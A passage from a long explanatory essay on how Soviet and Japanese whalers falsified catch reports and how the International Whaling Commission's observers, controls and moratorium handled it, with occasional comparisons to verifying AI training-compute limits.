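| All species, North Pacific | 169,615 | 194,177 |

Ivashchenko and Clapham give the worldwide shortfall as 178,726 whales in their abstract and 177,130 in their text. They don't explain the difference, but almost all of it seems to come from the North Pacific, where the true sperm whale records for a few fleets and years are missing. The higher total matches an allowance of 5,600 extra sperm whales for those gaps, the estimate in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2013), while the lower total includes only 4,000.

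Both are net figures, because the invented whales cancel out some of the missing ones. Adding up the differences for each species in each ocean shows that the Soviet Union left at least 190,000 whales out of its reports and invented at least 13,000.

Some of the secret reports were false as well. The managers of the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet recorded 267 humpbacks for 1967 and no right, gray or blue whales. The fleet's scientists and inspectors recorded 36 humpbacks, 132 right whales, 124 gray whales and 43 blue whales. Ivashchenko and colleagues trust the second set, but cannot say why anyone would leave protected whales out of a document that no outsider would see.

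Berzin criticised the hunt in secret reports for years. In one, he and two colleagues noted that, according to data presented at a 1961 whaling meeting in Moscow, 60 percent of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken in breach of the rules. He also advised the regional censors on whaling, and writes in his memoir that he did his best to stop confidential information from leaking.

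### How false data changed a rule

The IWC had set a minimum length of 11.6 metres for sperm whales. Males grow much larger than females, so the rule protected most females as well as young males. From 1966, Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of undersized females and reported many of them as males. That year the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet reported 3,327 sperm whales, including 153 females, but it had killed 5,752, including 3,660 females.

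By 1970–71 the reported total was nearly right, but the sexes were still badly wrong:

| Soviet sperm whale catch, North Pacific, 1970–71 | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 1,789 | 9,011 |
| Males | 12,290 | 5,725 |
| Total | 14,079 | 14,736 |

The reported total was less than 5 percent too low, so anyone who checked only the number of whales would have found little wrong. Japanese whalers were also falsifying the sex of their sperm whales. The Commission concluded that hunters were taking too many males, and in June 1972 it lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres so that they would take more females. The new rule made it legal to kill the animals that the Soviet fleets had already depleted.

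Developers could mislead regulators in a similar way by understating the compute used to train their strongest models. Dangerous capabilities would then seem to need less compute than they do, and regulators might set a compute threshold too low, burdening honest developers of weaker models.

### What other members noticed

Suspicion of the Soviet fleets began well before the largest illegal catches. In the early 1950s, rivals saw Soviet crews killing whales out of season, and the British whaling owner H. K. Salvesen tried to organise a boycott of a Commission meeting in Moscow. Soviet under-reporting was still fairly small then, and Ivashchenko and Clapham think some of the suspicion may have reflected a general distrust of the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates said that ships arriving early or leaving late had stopped in the tropics to train harpooners.

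The growth of the Soviet fleet was another clue, though it was less obvious at the time than in hindsight. By 1961–62 the Soviet Union had four Antarctic fleets for a 20 percent share of the catch, while Japan and Norway each had seven for about a third, so the share per fleet was similar. But the new Soviet ships were unusually large, and according to Ivashchenko and Clapham, two fleets could easily have caught the Soviet quota. The mismatch became more obvious as the catch limit fell. At 4,500 blue whale units (BWU), a 20 percent share was only 900 units. In 1966–67 the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* alone took 1,018 units, nearly all of the 1,067-unit quota it was supposed to share with two other fleets.

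In 1968–69 three Soviet fleets took 2,674 units in the Antarctic, more than the 2,469 that all countries together reported. Other countries may have assumed that the Soviet fleets had spare capacity because the Soviet Union was willing to whale at a loss. That was wrong, but it was plausible for a state-owned industry. Spare capacity is weak evidence of cheating when there is an innocent explanation, and the same would be true of a developer whose chips could do far more training than it declares.

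The Soviet data also looked wrong to scientists. In the early 1960s, the Committee of Three compared how many whales each country caught for a given amount of hunting. For the other countries this figure fell steadily, as did the average length of the whales. The Soviet numbers, in Holt's words, were "all over the place". Around that time, the Soviet fleet commander Alexei Solyanik advised Holt not to spend too much time trying to understand the Soviet figures. The committee left out most of the Soviet data, which was sensible for estimating the stocks but meant that nobody investigated why the data were so strange.

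Whale tags gave more direct evidence. Scientists fired numbered metal tags into living whales, and whalers who found a tag sent it back with details of the whale. Soviet fleets returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but reported finding one in a sperm whale and the other in a fin whale. The biologist R. G. Chittleborough published this in 1965 without naming the country responsible, and nobody followed it up.

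The strongest evidence came from the humpbacks that migrated past Australia and New Zealand. In the two seasons from 1959 to 1961, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic. The stocks collapsed within a few years, and land stations in both countries closed for lack of whales. The official statistics for 1961–62 list only 309 humpbacks for all the factory ships in the Antarctic, but the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* alone killed 2,176 that season. Anyone could see the collapse without Soviet figures, and the lawful catch was too small to explain it. At its 1963 meeting the Commission "took note" of a very sharp rise in humpback deaths but did not investigate.

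In the North Pacific, the Soviet Union usually reported the positions of its factory ships correctly. Large male sperm whales tend to live in colder waters, while females and their young stay in warmer ones. The Soviet fleets spent much of their time in the warmer waters, yet reported catching almost only males there. Ivashchenko and colleagues are surprised that this did not raise questions.

The Soviet Union may have given the IWC a false position for at least one factory ship. In June 1967, people on a flight to Nome, Alaska, photographed a Soviet catcher boat with its harpoon line out and a few gray whales nearby. A US Air Force plane then found a factory ship with whale carcasses on deck. According to the positions the Soviet Union gave the IWC, its nearest factory ship was almost 800 miles away.

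### Why nobody made an accusation

The convention had no procedure for reporting another country's violations. Each government reported its own, and the whaling countries resisted proposals to include violations seen by others. Holt recalled many comments at meetings and in the corridors about Soviet ships hunting in the wrong place or season. Few of these appeared in the Commission's final reports, though some survive in unpublished committee papers.

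But the Commission had heard evidence against another whaling operation despite lacking a procedure. In the mid-1950s, the Japanese delegation presented documents proving illegal catches by the *Olympic Challenger*, a factory ship owned by the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. The ship operated outside the IWC, so its accusers did not have to worry about driving a member away.

In 1960, Norwegian companies and officials met to discuss the terms on which Norway might return to the whaling convention. Some of them argued that the Soviet Union voted for strict rules only because it ignored them and saw them as "imposing restrictions on their competitors". They had some reason to think so, since Soviet delegates had criticised seven countries a few years earlier for objecting to a lower catch limit. But Norway did not raise the accusation in Commission meetings. The whaling countries were trying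 to divide the catch into national quotas, and Norway feared that the Soviet Union would withdraw from any agreement.

The other countries were being cautious to protect an agreement that the Soviet Union was already breaking on a large scale. In 1962–63, the first season under the national quotas, Soviet fleets took about 34 percent of the Antarctic catch instead of the agreed 20 percent. The caution would have made sense if the fleets had mostly been obeying the rules, because a withdrawal would then have led to much more killing. The other countries did not know the scale of the violations, and the best way to find out would have been to put foreign observers on the ships, which the Soviet Union delayed until 1972.

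Some potential accusers probably also worried about their own figures. Norwegian whalers suspected the Japanese of killing undersized whales. In 1964 the Scientific Committee complained that suspiciously many of the whales caught in various parts of the world were at or just above the minimum length. A country that called for an investigation of Soviet catches might have had to accept an investigation of its own.

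### The Japanese figures

Some of the evidence against Japanese land stations comes from retired staff and biologists who had kept the true figures. Isao Kondo, a former station manager, and the biologist Toshio Kasuya used these to show that a coastal company had falsified its catch figures. Kasuya had already found, in *Examination of the reliability of catch statistics* (1999), that the official numbers, lengths and sexes of sperm whales from the land stations were unreliable, though he could not determine how unreliable. False reporting of Bryde's whales continued after the Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986.

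For the Japanese factory ships in the North Pacific, no secret records have come to light. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015), in *What's the catch?*, therefore compared Japan's official figures with the true Soviet ones, which had become the most reliable record available. They looked at how many of the female sperm whales killed in 1968 and 1969 had reached the legal minimum of 11.6 metres:

| Fleets | Females killed | Legal length | Share |
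|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, as reported | 1,568 | 1,525 | 97.3% |
| Soviet, from secret records | 12,578 | 824 | 6.6% |

If the Japanese figures were correct, each Japanese catcher found legal-sized females at 7.6 times the Soviet rate in 1968 and 9.1 times in 1969. Better hunting is unlikely to explain the difference, since the Soviet crews were experienced and also looked for the largest animals because these counted for more towards their targets.

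The two countries might still have been hunting different groups of whales, so Ivashchenko and Clapham also compared catches from a single area of the eastern North Pacific. Over 14 days in August 1969, two Japanese fleets reported catching 461 females there, 454 of them of legal length. Three Soviet fleets that worked the same area that year killed 2,180 females, only 80 of them of legal length. By the time the Japanese arrived, the Soviet fleets had been hunting there for months, and Soviet scientists were complaining that whales were scattered and hard to approach.

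The unusually long female whales largely disappeared from the Japanese figures once foreign observers came on board. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) found the same implausible lengths in Japan's earlier Southern Hemisphere figures.

This is strong evidence that the Japanese fleets falsified lengths, but not that they hid whales. Kasuya, who had sailed on the factory ships, believed that they reported numbers and sexes correctly and changed only the lengths and the breeding condition of females. A less certain claim is that the fleets underreported baleen whales. Each Japanese catcher boat had its own quota and earned more for large whales, so crews reportedly killed several whales and delivered only the biggest. The historian Hiroyuki Watanabe estimates that this left several hundred whales per fleet out of the statistics.

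Private Japanese companies with ordinary commercial motives also reported false figures when nobody independent was checking, which makes it harder to blame the whole problem on Soviet central planning. However, Ivashchenko and colleagues knew of no evidence that Japan had cheated on the Soviet scale or that the highest levels of its government had approved a comparable plan.

### How much the hidden catch mattered

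Industrial whalers killed roughly 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century. Soviet fleets underreported their catch by almost 180,000, about 6 percent of that total, so most of the damage to whales worldwide came from reported catches, many of them made before the IWC existed.

This percentage greatly understates the harm, because much of the hidden catch came from species and stocks that the rules were supposed to protect. Exceeding the Antarctic catch limit slightly would have had little effect on a large stock. But for a species close to extinction, the legal catch was zero and every additional death mattered, much as a single hidden training run could defeat a per-run compute cap.

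The Soviet fleets killed just over 46,000 more Antarctic humpbacks than they reported. Fifty years after the largest catches, Oceania's humpbacks were still relatively few and were not recovering as scientists had expected. In the North Pacific, Soviet whalers killed 681 right whales and reported 11. They killed 529 of these in the Gulf of Alaska and the south-eastern Bering Sea, where the species had been starting to recover from nineteenth-century whaling. Those 529 whales are equal to about 0.3 percent of the Soviet Union's unreported catch worldwide, but they were probably most of the eastern population. Scientists more recently estimated that population at about 30 whales.

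## Why did observers come late, and what did they miss?

Norway proposed putting foreign observers on factory ships in 1954, but none sailed until 1972. The Soviet Union, often with Japan's help, caused much of the delay. Under the International Observer Scheme (IOS), Soviet and Japanese fleets then carried each other's observers, and some observers on Soviet ships knowingly let crews falsify the catch. Still, the scheme probably ended the worst of the cheating. A later plan for tighter control, the Revised Management Scheme (RMS), never got beyond negotiation.

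### One condition after another

The International Whaling Commission's (IWC) procedural rules kept Norway's proposal off its formal agenda until 1957. Two years later Norway and the Netherlands left the convention. The Soviet Union then refused to join talks about observers, arguing that a scheme would be "valueless" while any country with an Antarctic fleet remained outside. Ivashchenko and Clapham trace the Soviet delegation's later moves through the Commission's annual reports.

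A secret Soviet report from this period predicted that international inspection would begin soon. Under inspection, it said, the fleets could still catch some fin and blue whales, but mostly sei and sperm whales, and humpbacks would "disappear from the catch completely". In 1961–62 humpbacks made up 43 percent of the whales that the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet killed.

When Norway and the Netherlands came back, the Soviet delegation said talks would be useless until all five whaling governments had ratified their agreement on national quotas. Ratification took another year. The Soviet commissioner, the fisheries minister Alexander Ishkov, had also announced that Soviet ships would take observers only from communist countries. No other communist country had an Antarctic fleet, so this condition would have let Moscow choose its observers from among its political allies.

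The Commission nevertheless agreed in 1963 on draft rules that gave an observer the right to watch all of a fleet's operations, to establish the species, size, sex and number of the whales, and to see every record immediately. The Soviet government then said it would not start the scheme until the other countries had revised the national quotas to its satisfaction. Japan had spent heavily on quota shares, and it refused to discuss the quotas until everyone had accepted the observer rules and a voluntary catch limit for 1964–65. That season, the four Soviet fleets in the Antarctic killed 1,018 blue whales, 4,489 humpbacks and 350 right whales, all of them protected.

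In 1965 the Commission "strongly requested" that the whaling countries begin the observer scheme. Two of the three countries that still had Antarctic fleets promised to do so. The third, the Soviet Union, said it was also in favour, but wanted both the catch limit and the observers to cover land stations that caught Antarctic whales. This was sensible, since the land stations were taking a good part of the whales that the stocks could replace, but it gave the negotiators another point to disagree on. The 1963 agreement expired after the 1965–66 season, before any observer had sailed under it.

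Later in 1966 new quotas raised the Soviet Union's share from 20 to 30.5 percent, but the Commission did not accept the observer scheme until 1971. The delegations first argued over whether the same rules should cover ships and land stations, and then postponed the matter because it required an amendment to the Schedule. In the last four seasons before observers arrived, Soviet fleets took about 9,800 blue whale units (BWU) in the Antarctic, although their quota was below 1,000 a season.

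Most of these conditions sounded like requests for a fairer scheme, so other delegations could hardly refuse to discuss them. But meeting a condition never brought the Soviet Union any closer to accepting observers, which was a better clue to its intentions. Other countries also avoided observers, including Japan, which had its own false whale lengths to hide. Tønnessen and Johnsen, quoted by Ivashchenko and Clapham, credit several countries with a "remarkable degree of inventiveness" on the issue.

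### Observers with an interest in the catch

While Japanese observers sailed on Soviet factory ships, the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan at sea. The observers came from the Japanese whaling industry, so a strict observer would have reduced Japan's supply of meat.

Soviet whaling fleets kept cheating after 1972, though outsiders assumed for decades that they had stopped that year. Yuri Mikhalev, a biologist who had sailed with the fleets, reported this in a 2009 paper that he and two colleagues gave to the IWC's Scientific Committee. According to Science (2009), Mikhalev had once lost a research job for complaining too loudly about the fake data. He became suspicious of the later figures because too many whales were recorded as just over the legal length, and those lengths did not fit the other measurements of the same animals, which nobody had altered.

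Ivashchenko and colleagues quote Mikhalev's account of how the crew of the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* handled minke whales. The ministry's length-to-weight table made no allowance for thin or rotten animals, so crews met their targets by recording small whales as fewer, larger ones. The whalers called the unrecorded animals "green whales". They also recorded "air whales", which they never caught, to meet a target for a particular area or to explain the amount of product on board. In Mikhalev's example, a crew killed three or four minke whales and recorded two or three. If crews did this routinely, between a quarter and a third of the minke whales they killed went unrecorded. His evidence covers one fleet, though he thought other fleets probably did the same.

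Some observers knew about the illegal catch. In Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, the biologist Phillip Clapham said that the Japanese observer would ask for the score, as if at a football match, and the crew would answer "3-2". At other times, officers invited the observer to a cabin for food and a lot of vodka while the crew hauled illegal whales on deck.

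Even a sober and honest observer would have missed a lot, because one person could not watch all of the work. The crews who cut up the whales worked around the clock in two shifts, and those on the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* could process 200 small sperm whales in a day.

*Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, a one-page response to Mikhalev's paper by Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues, blames the way the scheme chose its observers. They came only from countries that had agreed to exchange them, and those countries had an interest in the whaling their observers inspected. The response therefore advises the Commission not to return to this scheme if it reopens commercial whaling.

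Even disinterested observers could be misled. From 1976 to 1986 the United States sent two observers to Japanese land stations, both biologists who spoke fluent Japanese and had no stake in the catch. In a statement printed in Ivashchenko and Clapham's North Pacific study, the observers' supervisor recalled that the Japanese side sent them to the wrong station, hundreds of miles away, or lied about when the whales would come in. They were lucky to see half of the landings in a season. Inspectors in data centres could have the same trouble if they relied on the operator to tell them where the chips were and when a training run would start.

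### What changed in 1972

In their Southern Hemisphere study of 2016, Clapham and Ivashchenko used the arrival of observers as a test of the Japanese figures. If Japanese crews had been adding to the lengths of undersized sperm whales, the share of long females should have dropped once a foreigner could check the measurements. They took the official Japanese records of 19,932 sperm whales killed between 1960 and 1979. For comparison they used the true records of one Soviet fleet, the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy*, which cover 23,938 sperm whales killed between 1960 and 1975. They then counted how many animals measured at least 11.6 metres, the legal minimum until 1972:

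| Sperm whales, Southern Hemisphere | Killed | At least 11.6 m | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese females, 1960–71 | 5,799 | 5,686 | 98.1% |
| Japanese females, 1972–79 | 1,665 | 152 | 9.1% |
| Soviet females, 1960–71 | 5,536 | 153 | 2.8% |
| Soviet females, 1972–75 | 4,153 | 171 | 4.1% |
| Japanese males, 1960–71 | 10,479 | 10,433 | 99.6% |
| Japanese males, 1972–79 | 1,989 | 1,277 | 64.2% |
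| Soviet males, 1960–71 | 8,655 | 6,514 | 75.3% |
| Soviet males, 1972–75 | 5,590 | 4,027 | 72.0% |

The two countries hunted in similar waters. Female sperm whales rarely go far south, and each country took only about twenty of them south of 50°S.

The Japanese share fell from 98 percent in 1971 to 20 percent in 1972 and 7.5 percent in 1973, faster than any real whale population changes. The earlier lengths were also unnaturally clustered, with 88.5 percent of the females between 11.6 and 12.0 metres. After 1971, only 8 percent were in that range, and two-thirds were shorter than 11.1 metres. In the North Pacific, the share of Japanese females at or above the old minimum fell from 97 percent in 1968–69 to 12 percent in 1973–74.

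This is very good evidence that the old figures were false, but weaker evidence that observers made the new ones accurate, because the Commission lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres in the same year. A Japanese crew that caught a ten-metre female no longer had any reason to overstate her length. Clapham and Ivashchenko credit the observers, but the figures don't show how much of the change came from the observers and how much from the looser rule.

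The Soviet rows are more useful here because they come from secret records of what the crews really killed. Long females became slightly more common in the catch after 1971. Clapham and Ivashchenko think this happened because observers kept the fleet from taking many whales below the new minimum. The change is small, though, and could have other causes.

Stronger evidence that the observers made a difference is that the large-scale, unrestricted Soviet catches ended when they came. An officer could hide a few extra minke whales by plying an observer with vodka, but could hardly hide two thousand humpbacks. The growing scarcity of whales must also have contributed. The scheme probably stopped the wholesale killing of protected species but left a good deal of smaller cheating in place. It would have done far more good in 1959, before the Soviet fleets destroyed the humpback stocks south of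 Australia and New Zealand.

### The Revised Management Scheme

After the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, its Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing a cautious method for calculating catch limits. The Commission accepted the method in 1994 but would not use it until members had also agreed on controls. The method and the controls were to form the Revised Management Scheme. The Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* mentions the newly revealed Soviet catches and calls for an inspection scheme that would deal with under-reporting.

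Progress was slow. The International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) lists what members had still not settled seven years into the talks, including how many observers to send, how to track the ships and who would pay. In 2004 the Commission's chairman, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a compromise package. The International Whaling Commission's *Report of the Revised Management Scheme Working Group* (2005) records what became of its main controls:

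| Control | Purpose | Still in dispute in June 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| International observers | Watch the hunt | Whether even the smallest boats must carry one |
| Vessel tracking | Show where boats hunt | Which boats; national or international system; live or periodic reports |
| DNA register and market sampling | Match meat on sale to declared whales | National system with outside audit, central IWC system, or none |
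| Catch documents | Follow products from the boat | National system, IWC system, or none |
| Compliance committee | Review how governments handle violations | How far the IWC should be involved in penalties |

The DNA register was the most original of these. Whalers would supply a tissue sample from every whale they killed, and a laboratory would store each whale's genetic profile. Anyone testing meat from a shop could then look for a match, and meat without one would have come from an undeclared whale. This check works even if no observer saw the kill, but only if someone outside the whaling country can test the meat and search the register.

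Britain wanted the compliance committee to be able to recommend a lower quota for a country that failed to punish violations, down to zero in extreme cases, but conceded that these recommendations would not be binding. Under the plan, quotas would also lapse every three years unless the Commission renewed them. A deadlock would then have stopped the hunt, instead of keeping the old catch limit in force as it had in the 1950s.

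Norway had put an inspector on every whaling boat since 1993, which cost about six million kroner (US$950,000) a year. On the smallest boats, a crew member had to stay ashore to make room. To replace the inspectors, Norway was developing a "blue box" that combined satellite positioning with sensors that detected when the crew fired a harpoon or hauled in a whale. The box encrypted the data it stored, could detect tampering and cost less than £8,500. Norway tried it on 13 boats in 2004 and on 29 the next year. It argued that a skipper would find it extremely hard to invent a logbook that matched the data.

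Britain, Australia, New Zealand and others objected that the box could not identify a whale's species, recognise a nursing mother or record how long an animal took to die. Norway answered that it took DNA samples from every whale, which would identify the species. The box was probably a good check on skippers, but it was less useful against a government that wanted to hide something, unless outsiders could also read the data.

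### Who blocked the agreement?

By the time the working group met in Ulsan, South Korea, in June 2005, the preparatory meetings had added more options than they had removed. The group had no text to offer, and the chairman declined to propose one. The Commission never adopted the RMS.

Whaling governments blamed their opponents. The Japanese official Joji Morishita wrote in 2006 that existing controls were adequate and that anti-whaling governments had used "delaying tactics". In Ulsan some delegations likewise complained that many of the demands were unrelated to sustainable whaling. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission*, a policy paper written a few years later, gives this complaint some support. Britain opposed all whaling except limited hunting by aboriginal communities, yet it set detailed conditions for any return to commercial catches, including that every member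 accept the complete RMS without objection. Britain called its proposals "not something to be traded or exchanged", an unusual position to take in a negotiation.

Clapham and several colleagues blamed the whaling countries in a reply to Morishita that Ivashchenko and Clapham quote. Norway and Japan had both built DNA registers but would not allow independent oversight of the registers or the sampling. Both also held that the IWC had no authority over markets. In Ulsan, Japan offered to share information about its labelling rules, but only voluntarily. Anti-whaling delegations said that after such a history they were entitled to insist on the best controls available.

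The Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe told Science that the history no longer applied, because whalers now hunted for meat rather than oil and had less incentive to deceive. Sidney Holt drew the opposite lesson from the Soviet figures and wanted a "watertight" international system.

Both sides' accusations seem largely right. Delay had protected the whalers in the 1960s, but by 2005 governments that wanted no whaling already had a catch limit of zero, and every unresolved detail helped keep it there. The whaling countries could go on hunting under exceptions in the convention, so they did not need to accept foreign auditors.

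The critics have the better case on the registers, since an audit would have been little trouble for an honest government. Ivashchenko and Clapham also suggest that the whaling countries refused an audit because they knew their inspection was flawed. But a government might also refuse because it expects the auditors to come from countries that want to end its whaling.

### Testing the meat

Geneticists found a way to check part of the catch without anyone's permission, by using DNA to identify the species in whale products on sale in Japan and South Korea. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, these surveys consistently found illegally taken species or other products that should not have been for sale. This weakens Walløe's argument, because people were evidently willing to break the rules for meat as well. The change from oil to meat had also made violations easier to detect, because a cut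 of meat comes from a single animal, whereas a tank of oil contains oil from many.

In 2007 the geneticist Scott Baker and two colleagues published a method for estimating how many whales enter the market. It relies on how often products from the same animal turn up more than once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first round of shopping yields meat from 100 different whales. A second round also yields 100, and ten of them are whales from the first round. The first 100 then make up about a tenth of the whales on the market, so the total is roughly

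100 × 100 / 10 = 1,000 whales.

If the government has reported only 500, its figures are wrong. The simple version assumes that every whale is equally likely to turn up in both rounds, which is only approximately true in real markets.

A survey like this cannot prevent a kill, and it misses meat that never reaches a shop. On its own, it can expose the sale of a protected species. But where some hunting of a species is legal, researchers need the register to tell whether a piece of meat came from a declared whale, and Japan and Norway would not open their registers to independent checks.

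## How did countries escape the limits lawfully, and what did the moratorium change?

A government could lawfully kill more whales than the International Whaling Commission (IWC) allowed by objecting to the limit, licensing the hunt as research or leaving the convention. A shipowner could also register a ship in a country that would not enforce the rules. Some of these options remained after the Commission set all commercial catch limits at zero, a measure known as the moratorium. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, estimates in *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) that Japan, Norway and Iceland have killed more than 44,000 whales since 1986. But the moratorium coincided with a steep fall in the catch.

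### The 90-day objection

An amendment to the IWC's rules takes effect 90 days after the Commission notifies its members. If any government objects in that time, the amendment is delayed another 90 days for everyone, and other governments can object during the delay. If one objects late in this second period, the rest still have 30 days to respond. The amendment then binds only the governments that have not objected.

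The extra time means that no fleet has to obey a limit its rivals have escaped. It also makes one country's objection more likely to lead others to object. All five Antarctic whaling countries objected to the first limit set for 1958–59, so it bound none of their fleets. Without a way to refuse limits, though, the whaling countries would probably never have joined a body that could bind them by a three-fourths vote.

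Norway objected to the moratorium in 1982 and has never withdrawn the objection. According to the IWC's *Total catches*, its whalers killed 379 minke whales in 1986 and 373 in 1987. Norway then suspended commercial whaling, though it killed 289 more whales under research permits between 1988 and 1994. It resumed the commercial hunt in 1993, killing 157 whales that year and a total of 15,375 from 1993 through 2022. None of this broke the convention. An objection never expires, and the country that makes it can set its own quota.

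Iceland voted against the moratorium but did not object in time. It left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the zero limit. Many members disputed its right to do this because it let Iceland make an objection it had declined to make twenty years earlier. Between 2006 and 2022 Icelandic whalers killed 1,454 whales under the reservation.

### Research permits

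Article VIII of the convention lets any member government permit its citizens to kill whales for scientific research. The government chooses the number, and the catch is exempt from every other rule in the convention. The Scientific Committee reviews the plans but cannot block them. The article also requires whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so selling the meat is legal.

Japan killed 1,941 minke whales in the Antarctic in 1986–87, its last commercial season there. It returned the next season with a research permit and took 273. The research catch grew to about 440 a year, and in 2005 Japan began a larger programme, JARPA II, with yearly targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. From 1987–88 to 2018–19, Japan killed 12,064 whales in its Antarctic research whaling, including those the crews lost.

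Australia sued Japan over JARPA II in the International Court of Justice in 2010. Japan argued that the government issuing a permit decides what counts as research. The Court disagreed. It accepted that JARPA II involved activities that could broadly be called scientific, but asked whether the programme's design and methods were reasonable for its stated aims. In March 2014 it ruled by twelve votes to four that they were not, and ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

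The judges examined whether the programme's numbers made sense, not what Japan secretly intended, and they did not treat the sale of meat as proof of a commercial hunt. Japan had roughly doubled its minke target without seriously studying whether it could use non-lethal methods. The programme was supposed to study competition between species, yet it had killed only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. The catch was also far below target, at 103 whales in 2012–13. Japan maintained that the smaller catches still gave useful results, which made it harder to explain why the research needed 850 minke whales a year. The programme had produced very few peer-reviewed papers from the whales it killed.

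Japan obeyed the order and caught no whales in the Antarctic in 2014–15. It then started a new research programme and caught 333 to 335 minke whales in each of the next four seasons, compared with an average of about 435 a season under JARPA II. In October 2015 it excluded disputes over living marine resources from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, which made a second case much harder to bring. The judgment ended one programme and probably made its successor smaller, but it left governments free to issue research permits.

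Japan openly reported how many whales it caught, and the dispute was over the purpose of the catch, so independent observers would not have solved this problem. A compute cap with an exemption for safety research could lead to the same kind of dispute, since a training run might serve both research and commercial ends.

### Japan's departure

A member can leave the convention on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January. In September 2018 Japan asked the Commission to allow some commercial whaling again, as part of a package of reforms, and lost by 41 votes to 27. It gave notice on 26 December. The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and Japan resumed commercial whaling the next month, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan. Japan restricted the hunt to its territorial sea and its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast.

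Japan's catch fell after it left the whaling convention. In 2018, its last full year of research whaling, it took 306 whales in the North Pacific and 334 in the Antarctic season that began that year. In 2020 it took 307 in all. It could no longer use research permits as a legal basis for hunting in the Antarctic. A commercial hunt there would also have been hard to defend, since the law of the sea requires countries to cooperate in conserving whales.

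Other members therefore lost influence over Japan's quotas, but the Antarctic no longer had whaling ships. This outcome owed a lot to Japan's own choices. Few customers wanted the meat, and a distant fleet was expensive to run. A country with a profitable high-seas hunt might have left and kept hunting.

### Ships under other flags

Aristotle Onassis sent the *Olympic Challenger* to the Antarctic in 1950 under the flag of Panama. Panama had joined the convention in 1948, so the rules applied to the ship. But only the country whose flag a ship flew could punish its crew, and Panama took little interest. The crew killed undersized and protected whales and hunted outside the permitted seasons.

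Peru, which was not then an IWC member, did more to stop Onassis than the Commission did. In November 1954 its navy seized the *Olympic Challenger* and several of its catcher boats within the 200-mile zone that Peru claimed. A Peruvian court imposed a $3 million fine, most of which Onassis's insurers paid. Norwegian whalers collected evidence from crew members and published it, and in 1956 Onassis sold the fleet to a Japanese company.

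The *Sierra*, a combined catcher and factory ship, is a clearer example of avoiding the limits by flying a non-member's flag. It hunted in the Atlantic in the 1970s under flags that included Somalia's and Cyprus's, and sold the meat in Japan. The convention did not bind those countries, so their ships could lawfully ignore its limits. Although IWC members could not board the *Sierra*, they could refuse to buy its meat. In 1979 the Commission called on members to ban imports of whale products from non-members, and Japan, the main market, banned them.

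An import ban worked against the *Sierra* because its owners had to sell abroad. A similar ban would have little effect today on Japan, which eats most of its own catch.

### The vote of 1982

In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The IWC rejected the idea that year by six votes to four. Instead it adopted a procedure, in force from 1975, that set catch limits stock by stock and fully protected the most depleted stocks. But scientists often could not agree on how large a stock was or how fast it could grow, and the Commission still had to set a limit.

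By July 1982, when the Commission voted on the moratorium, many countries with no whaling industry had joined. The moratorium needed three-fourths of the votes cast, or 24 of 32, and passed by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions. The Scientific Committee had not recommended a complete halt. Supporters of the moratorium argued that the data were too uncertain to set safe limits, while opponents answered that some stocks, especially of minke whales, were clearly large enough to hunt.

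The moratorium set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 Antarctic season and the 1986 coastal season. It left limits for aboriginal subsistence hunting in place. The Commission was to reassess the stocks and consider other limits by 1990. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, though Peru soon withdrew its objection.

The moratorium also reversed the effect of a deadlock, which now keeps the limit at zero. Opponents of whaling can keep it there with just over a quarter of the votes.

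### When the catch fell

The zero limit had little immediate effect. Japanese and Soviet fleets killed 4,969 minke whales in the Antarctic in 1985–86, the limit's first season, and the same number in 1986–87. The next table totals the commercial and research catches in the IWC figures. It excludes aboriginal hunting and known illegal catches, and counts each Antarctic season in the year it began.

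| Year | Under objection or reservation | Research permits | Outside the convention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | 0 | 6,361 |
| 1987 | 1,182 | 373 | 0 | 1,555 |
| 1988 | 0 | 348 | 0 | 348 |
| 1991 | 0 | 288 | 0 | 288 |
| 1995 | 218 | 540 | 0 | 758 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | 0 | 1,921 |
| 2014 | 897 | 196 | 0 | 1,093 |
| 2018 | 606 | 640 | 0 | 1,246 |
| 2022 | 729 | 0 | 270 | 999 |

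The catch fell by about 95 percent in two years, but only after the objecting countries stopped using their objections. It was lowest in 1991, then rose more than sixfold by 2005 as Norway resumed commercial whaling and Japan expanded its research programmes. The 2005 catch was still less than a third of the 1986 figure.

The moratorium looks less decisive in the longer history, because most of the decline in the annual catch came before it. Whalers worldwide killed more than 60,000 whales a year in the early 1960s. By 1982 they were killing roughly 13,000.

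### Why the whaling countries stopped

Depletion and poor profits explain most of that earlier decline. Britain, the Netherlands and Norway gave up Antarctic whaling in the 1960s because they could not find enough whales to pay for the voyages. Japan's companies merged their Antarctic fleets into a single firm in 1976. The Soviet Union's case suggests that money still mattered in the 1980s. The moratorium did not bind the Soviet Union because it had objected, and Russia inherited that objection. But the Soviet fleet stopped commercial whaling in 1987, when its ships were old and the hunt was costly, and Russia has not restarted it.

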